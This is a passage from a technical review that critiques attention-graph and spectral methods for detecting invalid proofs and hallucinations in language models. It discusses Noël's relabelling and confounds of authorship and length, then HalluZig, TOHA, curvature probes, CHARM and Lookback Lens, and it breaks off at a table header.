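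The 454 proofs, 154 valid and 300 invalid, are for problems in MiniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems. The problems are stated in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs. Noël ran every proof through seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and computed the spectral measures at every layer.

The simplest classifier compares one measure from one layer with a threshold. With HFER as the measure, a proof that falls below the threshold counts as valid. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the mean HFER is 0.170 for valid proofs and 0.333 for invalid ones (Cohen's d = 3.00).

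The table shows each model's results, with layers counted from zero and d given as an absolute value. Calibrated accuracy is that of the best rule combining two measures. Rules using a single measure are about as accurate, at 85.9% to 95.6%.

| Model | Best measure (layer) | d | Calibrated accuracy | Nested cross-validation | Held-out test | Proofs relabelled as valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
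| Llama-3.2-1B | Fiedler value (0) | 3.02 | 95.6% | 83.9% | 78.0% | 51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HFER (11) | 2.97 | 94.9% | 82.8% | 83.5% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HFER (30) | 3.00 | 94.1% | 85.9% | 82.4% | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Spectral entropy (0) | 2.93 | 94.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HFER (26) | 2.43 | 89.9% | 85.0% | 80.2% | 33 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness (25) | 3.30 | 93.8% | 84.8% | 75.8% | 51 |
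| Mistral-7B | Smoothness (26) | 2.09 | 86.1% | 83.9% | 73.6% | 36 |

### Three ways to score the same classifier

The three accuracy columns differ in how much the classifier could learn from the proofs it had to classify. For the calibrated figure, Noël chose the rule and its thresholds using all the proofs, then scored them on the same proofs. For the held-out test, he chose the threshold on one part of the data and applied it once to a separate fifth, about 91 proofs. Nested cross-validation tests a different group of proofs each time until it has covered them all, and it selects the measure, layer and threshold without using the group being tested.

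He attributes the gap between the calibrated and cross-validated figures to the difficulty of calibration, and argues that overfitting isn't the cause because the classifier has only one parameter, the threshold. But his other results suggest that a threshold is easy to set. If two groups follow bell curves of equal width and d is 3, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 93% of cases correctly, and a few hundred labelled proofs are enough to find it. In his own test on Llama-3.1-8B, setting the threshold 20% too high or too low reduced accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, compared with the 11.7-point drop from calibrated to held-out accuracy in that model.

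Noël also describes the method as training-free, but it needs some labelled proofs because thresholds don't carry over between models. The threshold for Llama-3.1-8B gave accuracies of only 49% to 52% on three other models, and he recommends about 50 labelled examples for each new model.

### Platonic validity

A more likely reason for the gap in accuracy is that Noël changed some of the labels. When the spectral rule accepted a proof that Lean had rejected, he inspected it and often judged it valid. In one example, the theorem states that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The proof is a single Lean command, `norm_num`, which evaluates numerical expressions. The theorem is true, but the compiler ran out of time.

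He concludes that the method detects "Platonic validity", meaning that the reasoning is logically coherent. Compiler validity also depends on time limits, missing imports and software versions. He changed the labels of 33 to 51 proofs per model from invalid to valid and reports his main results with the new labels.

It is reasonable to distinguish valid proofs from proofs that compile, since compilers do reject correct proofs for technical reasons. But rejected proofs were rechecked only if the spectral rule had already accepted them, so every correction turned an error of the rule into a success. For Llama-3.1-8B, correcting 39 of the 454 labels raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, from about 85.5% to 94.1%. A rule that always answers "invalid" would score 66% on the old labels and 57% on the new ones, so the method's advantage over that rule is about 19 points on the old labels and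 37 on the new.

The 85.5% figure is close to the 85.9% from nested cross-validation. Noël marks many of his accuracy tables as based on corrected labels, but not the ones for cross-validation and the held-out test. If those two results used the original labels, relabelling would explain much of the gap.

Relabelling can also inflate d. Suppose a measure has nothing to do with validity, so its values for 154 valid and 300 invalid proofs follow the same bell curve. Moving the 51 invalid proofs with the lowest values into the valid group produces a d of about 0.7. This is well short of 3, but it is a medium to large effect by the usual convention.

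The corrected labels also differ between models. Llama-3.2-1B has 51 additional valid proofs and Qwen2.5-7B has 33, so at least 18 proofs count as valid for the first model and invalid for the second. A proof's logical validity can't depend on which model processes it. Noël reports that the lists overlap substantially and that proofs accepted across several models were overwhelmingly correct. A proper test would have used a single corrected list, drawn up by people who checked all 300 rejected proofs without having seen the spectral scores.

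Noël interprets the remaining errors in psychological terms, calling invalid proofs that the rule accepts "confidently wrong" and saying that valid proofs it rejects involved real cognitive effort. The spectrum would then reflect the model's certainty as well as the proof's validity, but showing this would require an independent measure of certainty. Without one, almost any misclassification can count as support for the theory, because an accepted proof labelled invalid can be explained as either correct after all or a case of overconfidence.

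### Human and model authors

In the original data, humans wrote every valid proof and a model generated every invalid one. A detector of machine-written text would classify all 454 proofs correctly without any information about logic. There is a real risk that the attention measures also detect authorship rather than validity, because Noël cites his own earlier work as showing that similar measures can detect "authorship alternation (voice shifts)".

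His first control uses only model-generated proofs. It compares 16 relabelled proofs, which Lean had rejected for technical reasons, against 16 randomly chosen proofs with logical errors. The Fiedler value in the final layer differed between the groups (d = 1.30, p = 0.002). Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval for d is wide, from roughly 0.5 to 2.1. The other spectral measures showed no significant difference.

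Even this result is hard to interpret, since the 16 proofs were in the valid group only because the spectral rule had accepted them. If the rule responds to some feature of style, the relabelled proofs will share that feature, and comparing them with random rejected proofs will show it again.

Noël says the other measures did not reach significance because the sample was small, but it is large enough to detect strong effects. If HFER had a true d of 1.5 in this comparison, half the value he reports for the full data, the test would have found a significant difference about 98% of the time. Most of HFER's advantage in the full data probably comes from something other than the difference tested here.

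When he compared human proofs with model proofs, three simpler measures (the entropy of the attention weights, their inequality and the size of the largest weight) gave d values of 1.36 to 1.76. In the comparison between model proofs, all three were below 0.2. He infers that these measures had been detecting authorship, and the same inference would apply to HFER. The results also show that a change of author can shift simple attention statistics by more than a standard deviation.

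He estimates that about half of the Fiedler value's original signal reflects authorship and the rest logical structure, because d fell from 3.02 to 1.30. But the 3.02 comes from layer 0 of Llama-3.2-1B and the 1.30 from the final layer, so their ratio is weak evidence about authorship. His comparison of HFER with the simpler measures is also uneven, because he picked the best layer for HFER but averaged the others over all layers.

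Noël also points out that 156 of 160 combinations of measure and layer in Llama-3.1-8B differ significantly between valid and invalid proofs, even after correcting for multiple tests. This rules out a lucky choice of layer but not authorship, which could also affect nearly every layer.

### Damaged proofs and the length problem

For the second control, Noël damaged 40 valid human proofs by deleting steps or inserting the wrong lemmas. This keeps the author constant, at least for the parts that remain. He then compared the damaged proofs with all 154 valid ones, using Llama-3.2-1B.

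| Measure | Layer | Valid proofs | Damaged proofs | d (without sign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | 6 | 0.455 | 0.433 | 0.90 |
| Fiedler value | Last | 0.547 | 0.530 | 0.90 |
| HFER | 6 | 0.099 | 0.121 | 1.06 |
| HFER | Last | 0.331 | 0.378 | 1.10 |
| Smoothness | 6 | 0.970 | 0.986 | 1.17 |
| Smoothness | Last | 0.646 | 0.627 | 1.12 |
| Spectral entropy | 6 | 1.999 | 1.800 | 1.13 |
| Spectral entropy | Last | 3.012 | 2.790 | 1.09 |

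All eight differences are significant, and he concludes that the signature tracks logical coherence. This control gives better evidence than the first because the spectral rule wasn't used to choose the groups. But deleting a step also shortens the proof, and he doesn't report trying to match the lengths. Removing a fifth of the tokens lowers the maximum possible spectral entropy, $\log N$, by 0.22, the same size as the drop in the last layer. The actual entropy need not follow its maximum, but this control can't separate the effect of a missing step from that of a shorter text. Replacing each lemma with a wrong one of the same length, and comparing each damaged proof with its own original, would separate the two effects.

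Even at face value, the effect is much smaller than in the main experiment. In the last layer of the same model, mean HFER is 0.332 for valid proofs and 0.450 for invalid proofs written by models. Damaging the logic raised the mean to 0.378, about two fifths of the way to the figure for invalid proofs. Something other than the kinds of damage he tested must account for the rest of the difference.

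Noël addresses length directly by dividing the proofs into five groups of equal size. The accuracy of the calibrated rule in Llama-3.1-8B varies little between them:

| Length in tokens | Proofs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 91 | 97.8% |
| 50 to 100 | 91 | 93.4% |
| 100 to 200 | 90 | 91.1% |
| 200 to 400 | 91 | 95.6% |
| Over 400 | 91 | 92.3% |

He takes this to confirm that the method doesn't use length as a proxy. The table would support him if valid and invalid proofs were equally common in every group, but he doesn't give the share of valid proofs in each group, so we can't compare the accuracies with chance. If nearly all the shortest proofs were valid and nearly all the longest invalid, a rule based on length alone would also score well in both groups.

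### Separation in the first layer

Several of the largest differences occur in layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process the text. In Llama-3.2-1B, the Fiedler value in that layer averages 0.536 for valid proofs and 0.412 for invalid ones, giving a d of 3.02, the highest for that model. HFER in layer 0 gives a d between 2.88 and 3.00 in all three Llama models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best measure is spectral entropy in layer 0.

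The queries and keys of the first layer depend only on each token and its position. At that stage, the representation of a lemma's name contains nothing about the steps before it, so the attention weights can depend on vocabulary, formatting and length, but not on whether the lemma follows from those steps. A difference of three standard deviations in this layer means that the two groups of texts already differ strongly in surface features.

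In Noël's appendix, the comparison with the smallest p-value for Llama-3.1-8B is HFER in layer 0. This also conflicts with his claim that valid and invalid proofs are indistinguishable in layers 0 to 10 of that model and separate as reasoning deepens.

The later layers may still add information about logic. Measuring this would require comparing proofs that look alike in the first layer and checking whether valid and invalid ones diverge in later layers.

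### Easy proofs, hard proofs and ordinary language

When proofs were grouped by length, accuracy was highest, at 97.8%, for those under 50 tokens, although a signature of reasoning should be easiest to find in the proofs with the most reasoning. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the share of valid proofs in that group is unknown.

A short proof may consist of a single tactic (a Lean command), with no intermediate steps. When the tactic `norm_num` succeeds, for example, Lean does the calculation. If the method classifies such proofs well, it may be detecting something simpler than a chain of inferences, such as the typical form of the text.

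Noël instead grouped the proofs by the source of the problem. Accuracy was 100% on proofs from two elite competitions (the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam), 93.5% on those from standard competitions and 87.2% on the rest. He wrote that the signature seems more pronounced for complex reasoning. But the elite group contained only 12 proofs, so its confidence interval extends down to 73.5%. The source of a problem is also a poor guide to how complex a particular proof is.

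He tested informal mathematics with Llama-3.2-1B on 227 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with answers in ordinary language. Of the solutions, 53 were valid. The best d was 0.78, for the Fiedler value in layer 14, and the accuracy was 77.1% (175 solutions). Always answering "invalid" gives 76.6% (174 solutions), which is only one fewer.

Noël emphasises that the single threshold beat two trained classifiers, a random forest with 74.5% accuracy and a logistic regression with 69.6%, and calls this "inverse overfitting". Both classifiers did worse than always giving the same answer, so beating them shows little. On a balanced subset of 98 solutions, which is a fairer test, the threshold was 68.4% accurate, against 50% for guessing, so the measure does carry some information about informal solutions.

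The best measure in this test was also different. Noël mostly relies on HFER for formal proofs, and he explains the change by saying that invalid formal proofs contain local irregularities, whereas a faulty argument in ordinary language reads smoothly but loses its connection to the premises. This is plausible, but he proposed it to explain the result and didn't test it separately.

### A signature that changes from model to model

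Noël describes the signature of valid proofs as lower HFER, higher entropy, higher smoothness and a higher Fiedler value. He states that these directions are consistent across all architectures, but his appendix contradicts this. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs have lower entropy than invalid ones in layer 25 (1.824 against 2.450) but higher entropy in layer 27 (3.026 against 2.437). In Llama-3.1-8B, valid proofs have lower smoothness throughout layers 8 to 13. Damaged proofs had higher smoothness than intact ones in one layer and lower smoothness in another.

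The entropy difference reverses again in an eighth model, a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. In layer 14, the entropy is 2.17 for valid proofs and 2.52 for invalid ones. Noël had interpreted high entropy in the other models as a sign that valid proofs engage diverse relationships between tokens, but here he interprets low entropy as a sign of focused attention. Because he has an explanation for either direction, the entropy result can't support the theory. The separation in this model was also weaker on a balanced sample of 100 proofs, with a d of about 1.6, though it rose to 2.73 on all 454.

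He attributes the unusual result for Mistral-7B to sliding window attention, which lets each token attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. He suggests that this moves the signal from HFER to smoothness. But he estimates that proofs typically have fewer than 1,000 tokens, and in a text that short every token can attend to all earlier ones, as in the other models. Phi-3.5-mini has no such window in his comparison, and its best measure is also smoothness. For Mistral-7B itself, nested cross-validation most often chose HFER.

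Some of the published values also can't come from the published formulas. Smoothness must lie between 0 and 1 by its formula, but the tables contain averages as high as 1.012 in Llama-3.2-3B and as low as −0.144 in Phi-3.5-mini. Noël treats negative values as signs of rough signals and values above 1 as a sign of degenerate attention, but the formula allows neither. The study's highest d, 3.30, is based on smoothness in Phi-3.5-mini.

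The comparison of head-averaging methods has a similar defect. The two methods that are identical by Noël's formula differ in d (3.00 against 2.91) and in accuracy. A wrongly computed quantity can still separate two groups, so these discrepancies don't prove that the separation is false. But nobody can interpret the quantity as smoothness until the code and the formula agree. Noël has published the code and a Python library, `spectral-trust`, so other researchers can look for the cause.

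### The induction-head ablation

The controls so far concern correlation. The version Noël submitted for review also describes an intervention on induction heads, which search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model copy what came next. Noël suspected that these heads produce the spectral signature. He set the queries of the strongest ones in Llama-3.1-8B to zero while the model processed valid proofs, and measured how the spectrum changed.

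The Fiedler value rose in layers 4 to 10. Noël calls this a loss of connectivity and writes that the graph "physically fractures". But he defines a higher Fiedler value as meaning a better-connected graph, and he lists this as a mark of valid proofs. By that definition, disabling the heads made the maps look more valid. He similarly describes a rise from 0.533 to 0.552 in the mixture-of-experts model as a degradation.

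The way the heads were disabled is also a reason to expect a rise. A query of zeros has a dot product of 0 with every key, so the softmax gives the same weight to all tokens up to that point. The disabled head therefore attends evenly, and its graph has a Fiedler value of 0.5 at any length. If the original head had a less connected graph, disabling it tends to raise the value for the whole layer with any text, valid or not. Disabling an equal number of other heads, and repeating the test on invalid proofs, would show whether induction heads or validity matter.

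Noël concluded from the ablation that the signature is "not a spurious correlation". In his limitations section at the time, he wrote that active induction circuits cause the signature, but that he hadn't tested whether enforcing a smooth spectrum would produce valid reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show that the signature is related to valid reasoning. He measured how changing some attention heads affected attention and hidden states, but not whether it made the models worse at writing proofs or at telling valid ones from invalid ones.

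## Loops, bottlenecks and learned graph classifiers

Topological methods count the separate pieces and loops of a graph and record how long each one lasts, instead of computing eigenvalues. Other detectors look for bottlenecks link by link or train a neural network on the graph itself.

### Pieces and loops in a small graph

Persistent homology tracks the pieces and loops of a graph as a threshold changes. In the example "Ice melts in spring", we can ignore the direction of the links, start with a threshold so high that none remain, and lower it step by step.

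| Cut-off | New link | Weight | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | – | 4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Ice–melts | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Ice–spring | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Ice–in | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | melts–in | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | in–spring | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | melts–spring | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |

Each token is born as a separate piece. When a link joins two pieces, one of them dies, so the deaths are at 0.75, 0.6 and 0.5, and the last piece survives. The loops are born at 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. They never die, because lowering the cut-off only adds links. (In some versions of the method, which fill in every triangle, a loop of three tokens dies as soon as it is born.) The list of births and deaths is called a barcode and has one bar for each piece or loop.

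The number of independent loops follows from a simple count:

$$\text{loops}=\text{links}-\text{tokens}+\text{pieces}$$

With all six links present, this gives 6 − 4 + 1 = 3.

### HalluZig

Samaga and colleagues follow loops through a model's layers instead of through a falling cut-off. They keep the strongest 10% of the links in each layer's head-averaged map. Links both appear and disappear from one layer to the next, so they use zigzag persistence, which can handle both changes, unlike ordinary persistent homology. It first adds the next layer's links to the current graph, then removes those the next layer lacks. A loop survives the step only if the next layer has all of its links.

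For example, the loop Ice–melts–in might appear in layers 1 and 2. If layer 3 lacks the link between "melts" and "in", the loop ends and its bar covers two layers. In general, the number of bars that span a run of layers equals the number of loops in the links that all those layers share. So HalluZig essentially measures how stable the strongest links are from layer to layer.

Samaga and colleagues expect true statements to produce lasting loops, as the model consolidates a concept, and hallucinations to produce many short-lived ones. But they discard all bars shorter than five layers as noise, including the short-lived loops they associate with hallucination. A lasting loop also may not reflect a concept. If each token's links to the first token and to the preceding token are among the strongest in every layer, a 100-token text has at least 98 loops that last through the whole network, regardless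 of its content.

Length is a bigger problem. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs of different tokens, so the strongest 10% give 495 links. By the formula above, the graph has between 396 and 464 loops, depending on how the links are arranged. At 200 tokens the range is 1,791 to 1,927. Doubling the length more than quadruples the number of loops, while rearranging the links changes it by less than a fifth. Samaga and colleagues don't report a control for length. The five-layer filter removes some loops, but the number that remain still depends on length.

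They turn each barcode into three kinds of features: a heatmap of births and deaths, the number of loops alive at each stage, and the entropy of the lifetimes. They then train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on labelled texts. The table gives the AUROC for the heatmap, usually the best of the three. FAVA is a collection of encyclopedia-style passages labelled by humans. NQ-Open and TruthfulQA are sets of questions, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers to them.

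| Texts | Model | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, mean of five runs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Llama-2-7B | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.723 (LLM-Check) |
| FAVA | Llama-3-8B | 0.826 | 0.789 | 0.682 (LLM-Check) |
| FAVA | Vicuna-7B | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.717 (LLM-Check) |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 (LapEigvals) |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.693 (LapEigvals) |
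| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 (LapEigvals) |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.539 (LapEigvals) |

The paper's main results are from its best runs, and the means are in an appendix. On mean scores, LapEigvals, the Laplacian method of Binkowski and colleagues, is ahead on NQ-Open for both models. LLM-Check's attention score is a weak baseline because it doesn't learn from labels. The TruthfulQA result is also uncertain, since 711 of the 817 answers fell into one class and 91 into the next largest. A test set made from a fifth of the data would contain about 18 answers from that second class.

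The most informative result comes from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written summaries in which people marked the hallucinations. The AUROC was 0.734 when Llama-2-7B, which wrote the summaries, processed them. It was 0.729 with Llama-2-13B and 0.745 with Mistral-7B, which processed the same summaries through forced scoring. Samaga and colleagues present this as robustness, which it is for a practical detector. But the substitute models had access only to the text, so whatever distinguishes hallucinated summaries from accurate ones must be recoverable from the text. This weakens the researchers' claim to detect how the writing model reached its conclusion.

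A classifier trained on Vicuna-7B's attention maps of FAVA passages beat LLM-Check by 3% on Llama-3-8B's maps, and one trained on Llama-3-8B's maps beat it by 7% on Vicuna-7B's. Samaga and colleagues infer that different models may behave similarly when they hallucinate, but they didn't test transfer between datasets. Both models processed passages from the same collection, so a detector that responded to passage length would transfer just as well.

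They acknowledge that averaging the heads may hide a single abnormal head. In a layer with 32 heads, a link that gets all the attention of one head and none from the others has an average weight of only 0.03. In a tuning test, changing the cut-off to keep between 5% and 30% of the links had little effect on the heatmap's AUROC, which stayed between 0.715 and 0.735. The AUROC for the entropy of the lifetimes varied more, from 0.670 to 0.754, and on RAGTruth it was barely better than chance (0.515 to 0.530).

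### TOHA and the distance to the prompt

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues (2025) ask how well a response is tied to its prompt. Their method, TOHA, is meant for retrieval-augmented generation, where the prompt contains documents that the answer should be based on. It builds a separate graph for each attention head rather than averaging across heads.

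The distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them, and the prompt counts as a single connected block. TOHA finds the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects every response token to this block, directly or through other response tokens (a minimum spanning forest). The topological divergence is that total distance divided by the number of response tokens. If the prompt is "Ice melts" and the response is "in spring", the forest links "in" to "Ice" (distance 0.5) and "spring" to "Ice" (0.4), so the divergence is 0.9/2 = 0.45.

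In the version of *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* published at the language-processing conference ACL, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) report that higher divergence in specific heads correlates with unfaithful answers, and that this doesn't depend on the dataset. This is an advantage over LapEigvals, whose classifier transferred badly. Their method, TOHA, needs only a small number of labelled examples, and its results were the best or competitive on several question-answering and summarisation benchmarks.

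A low divergence is still hard to interpret as faithfulness to the documents. If every response token puts all its attention on the first token of the prompt, all the distances are 0, and so is the divergence, even though the response has drawn nothing from the documents. Bazarova and colleagues themselves relate their score to attention on the first token. The divergence is also 0 if every token attends only to the preceding one, because the chain eventually leads back to the prompt. The divergence is low whenever each response token has at least one strong link along a path to the prompt, whichever prompt token that path reaches.

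Dividing by the length of the response only partly removes the effect of length. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, a 10-token response has a divergence of 0.93 after a 10-token prompt and 0.99 after a 100-token prompt. The divergence is higher after the longer prompt because the same attention is spread over more tokens, so each link gets less.

### Curvature as a sign of bottlenecks

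Curvature is a number for each link in a graph. A strongly negative value is supposed to mean that a lot of information has to pass through that link. In the simplest version of Forman-Ricci curvature, where every token and link has weight 1,

$$F(u,v)=4-\deg(u)-\deg(v)$$

where the degree of a token is its number of links. A link in the middle of a chain has a curvature of 0. In a star of 100 tokens, every link has a curvature of 4 − 99 − 1 = −96.

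This formula doesn't account for other paths between the two linked tokens. Suppose a single link joins two groups of ten tokens, and every token is linked to all the others in its group. The joining link is a true bottleneck and has a curvature of 4 − 10 − 10 = −16. A typical link within a group has a curvature of −14, even though its two tokens are also connected through each of the other eight. The formula can therefore give links in a crowded neighbourhood almost the same curvature as a bottleneck.

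In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) apply a weighted version of curvature to attention maps. They describe part of the formula as a penalty that measures alternative routes through triangles. As published, however, the penalty adds up terms for all the neighbours of each token without checking whether any neighbour is linked to both tokens, as a triangle requires. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and the reasoning-oriented Qwen3-32B. Hallucinated answers to NQ-Open had lower curvature than sound ones in most last-layer heads of all four models.

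Their detector doesn't use this curvature, which is costly to compute on long texts. It uses two cheaper substitutes, calculated for each head:

- **Outgoingness** is the attention that the two tokens of a link give to other tokens. It equals 2 minus the self-attention of the two tokens, because every row sums to 1. The detector uses its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.
- **Joint entropy** measures how evenly the head's attention is spread over all the links.

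So a large part of the detector depends on self-attention, as LLM-Check's score does. The 10th percentile of outgoingness alone has a mean AUROC of 0.781 across the 16 combinations of model, question set and sampling temperature, compared with 0.804 for all four features together. LapEigvals averages 0.775, and EigenScore, which generates several answers and measures how much they vary, averages 0.773. In three of the 16 combinations a baseline did better than the probe, although Jalilifard and colleagues write that their probe consistently outperformed the baselines.

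Entropy is meant to stand in for curvature because evenly spread attention maximises the entropy and minimises the penalty, so the two should rise and fall together. In Llama, though, hallucinated answers had lower curvature and higher entropy. Both results could arise if the hallucinated answers were longer, because a longer text adds more terms to the penalty, which lowers the curvature, and gives the attention more links to spread over, which raises the entropy. Only the number of features is independent of response length, although Jalilifard and colleagues describe the features themselves that way. They don't compare the lengths of hallucinated and sound answers.

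The direction of the effect also depends on the model. Hallucinated answers had more self-attention in most heads of Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, and less in most heads of Llama and Mistral. Jalilifard and colleagues describe both patterns as impaired context sharing. But they define high outgoingness as a sign of broader sharing, and they found high outgoingness for hallucinations in Llama. The label explains very little if it covers both more and less sharing. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmful bottlenecks from attention sinks or gaps in the model's knowledge. They don't report testing a classifier on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

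### CHARM

In the detectors described so far, people decide which property of the graph matters. CHARM, from *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025), instead learns this with a graph neural network, a network that takes a graph as its input.

Each token is a node that carries its attention weight on itself in every head, and optionally its hidden state from one layer. Two tokens are linked if the attention weight between them is above 0.05 in at least one head. Each link carries its separate weights from all heads and layers, with those below the cut-off set to 0. The network then updates each token's features over one to three rounds. In each round, a small neural network computes a message from every token that the receiving token attends to, based on the sending token's features and the weights on the link. The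 receiving token averages these messages and uses the result to update its own features. After the last round, a final network gives a hallucination score for each token or for the whole answer.

Frasca and colleagues prove that this design can imitate LLM-Check's attention score and Lookback Lens, a detector based on how attention is divided between the prompt and the response so far. The proof shows that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them.

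They first tested CHARM on Llama-2-7B's answers based on documents (NQ) and news summaries (CNN), scoring individual tokens. With attention alone, the AUROC was 0.748 and 0.754. The best simpler methods reached 0.730 and 0.744. Adding hidden states made CHARM worse on both. Three further tests used whole answers from Mistral-7B to questions about films (Movies), sentences that test for gender bias in interpreting pronouns (Winobias), and arithmetic problems (Math):

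| Method | Movies | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM, attention only | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
| CHARM, attention and hidden states from layer 24 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |
| Best linear classifier on hidden states | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| LapEigvals | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| Plain average of self-attention over linked tokens | 0.786 | 0.638 | 0.774 |

Of these datasets, Math comes closest to testing reasoning, though its labels still record only whether the answer was correct. On Math, attention-only CHARM did worse than a linear classifier on hidden states. It also did slightly worse than simply averaging each token's self-attention with that of the tokens it attends to, which involves no learned messages.

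Frasca and colleagues tested how much the graph contributed by training the network on the node features alone. On CNN, the AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708. On Math, where the full version used hidden states from layer 32, it fell only from 0.817 to 0.806. So for arithmetic, individual tokens provided nearly all the signal without any information about which token attends to which.

The larger drop on CNN is hard to attribute to the shape of the graph. Removing the links also removes their weights, so the reduced network loses all information about attention between different tokens. The drop could come from losing simple totals, such as each token's attention to the prompt, rather than from losing the pattern of connections. Keeping each token's weights but attaching them to randomly chosen earlier tokens would distinguish these two explanations.

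Most of what CHARM learns from attention is present in the few strongest links. Frasca and colleagues varied the cut-off for keeping links on NQ and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged tokens are truly hallucinated as the detector flags more of them. Raising the cut-off from 0.001 to 0.5 reduced the average graph from about 198,000 links to about 1,100, but lowered the score only from 40.1% to 38.4%.

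Frasca and colleagues examined the effect of length more carefully than the other studies did. When they divided the CNN test set into five groups by length, CHARM's AUROC didn't decline on longer texts, and a version trained on texts of up to about 1,200 tokens scored 0.745 on longer ones. A detector that relied only on total length would do little better than chance within such a group, so total length is unlikely to explain the CNN result. A token's position in its response could still contribute, because the groups don't hold it constant. They also kept each response's tokens together in either the training set or the test set, which the original version of the two datasets didn't guarantee.

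CHARM still transferred poorly between datasets. When trained on NQ and tested on CNN, it had an AUROC of 0.641, compared with 0.754 when trained on CNN itself. When trained on CNN and tested on NQ, it had an AUROC of 0.655, compared with 0.748 when trained on NQ. Lookback Lens did better in the first case (0.686) and worse in the second (0.620). Much of what CHARM learned was apparently specific to the dataset, since a general signature of hallucination should carry over from answering questions to summarising news, especially when the same model wrote both sets of texts.

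### Graphs of neurons

Graph probing studies from 2025 and 2026 also train classifiers on graphs taken from language models, but the nodes in these graphs are neurons, meaning individual components of the hidden states. A link records how strongly two neurons' activity correlates across the tokens of a text. Shuffling the order of the hidden states after the model has computed them leaves every correlation unchanged, so the graph doesn't record which tokens attended to which. A result about neuron graphs is therefore no evidence for or against a claim about the shape of an attention map.

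Text length also affects neuron graphs, because a fixed correlation cut-off admits more accidental links in short texts. Two unrelated neurons typically show a chance correlation of about 0.2 in a text of 26 tokens and 0.05 in a text of 401.

Both kinds of graph also change with the words of the text, so a classifier may learn topics or phrasings that happen to correlate with the label. A useful control is a classifier trained on only the text of the same examples. If it does as well as the graph classifier, the graph adds nothing to detection. Samaga, Jalilifard, Frasca and their colleagues compare their methods with other detectors but do not report this baseline.

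## Concentrated attention, spread-out attention and attention sinks

Several detectors measure how a token divides its attention, without using a graph. The token may concentrate its attention on a few earlier tokens or spread it over many, and it may attend mostly to the prompt, the model's own output or an attention sink. A common intuition is that a model concentrates its attention when it has the relevant information and spreads it widely when it is guessing, but some researchers expect the opposite.

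### Measures of a single row

The entropy of a row of the attention matrix, with weights $a_1,\dots,a_T$, is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_i\log a_i$$

The entropy is 0 when one token gets all the attention and $\log T$ when all $T$ tokens get the same amount. In "Ice melts in spring", the row for "spring" is 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the four terms are 0.31, 0.23, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 1.09, out of a maximum of 1.39.

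The Kullback-Leibler divergence can also measure how far the row is from a reference distribution. If the reference is perfectly even attention, the divergence is $\log T-H$, or 0.30 for "spring". A high value means concentrated attention.

A longer text can raise both the entropy and the divergence of a head's attention, even if the head follows the same rule. Suppose a head always gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly. Going from 100 to 200 tokens raises its entropy from 2.51 to 2.79 and its divergence from 2.09 to 2.51. The attention has become more spread out as measured by entropy, but more concentrated as measured by divergence.

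Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, introduced the lookback ratio, which compares the average attention on a prompt token with the average on a token of the response so far:

$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{\bar A_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar A_{\text{prompt}}+\bar A_{\text{response}}}$$

The attention comes from the token just before the one the model is about to generate, as *LEMON* (2026) spells out. If the prompt is "Ice melts" and the response so far is "in spring", the averages are 0.35 and 0.15, and the ratio is 0.7. (*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* prints the formula with the response average on top, which would give 0.3.)

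Because the ratio uses average attention per token, attention spread evenly over all tokens always gives 0.5. With other patterns, the ratio can depend on the position in the response. For example, if a head always gives half its attention to a 1,000-token prompt and half to the response, its ratio is 0.01 after 10 response tokens and 0.09 after 100.

The sink score is computed from a column of the attention matrix instead of a row. It is the average attention that a token receives from itself and all later tokens. LapEigvals subtracts the token's self-attention from this average.

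### Lookback Lens

Chuang and colleagues expected a model to hallucinate more when it attends less to the documents it was given. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents, and GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages. They trained a logistic regression to classify passages using the lookback ratios of all 1,024 heads and, for comparison, trained the same kind of classifier on hidden states. The table gives the AUROC for both, with hidden states from layer 28.

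| Text to classify | Trained on | Tested on | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
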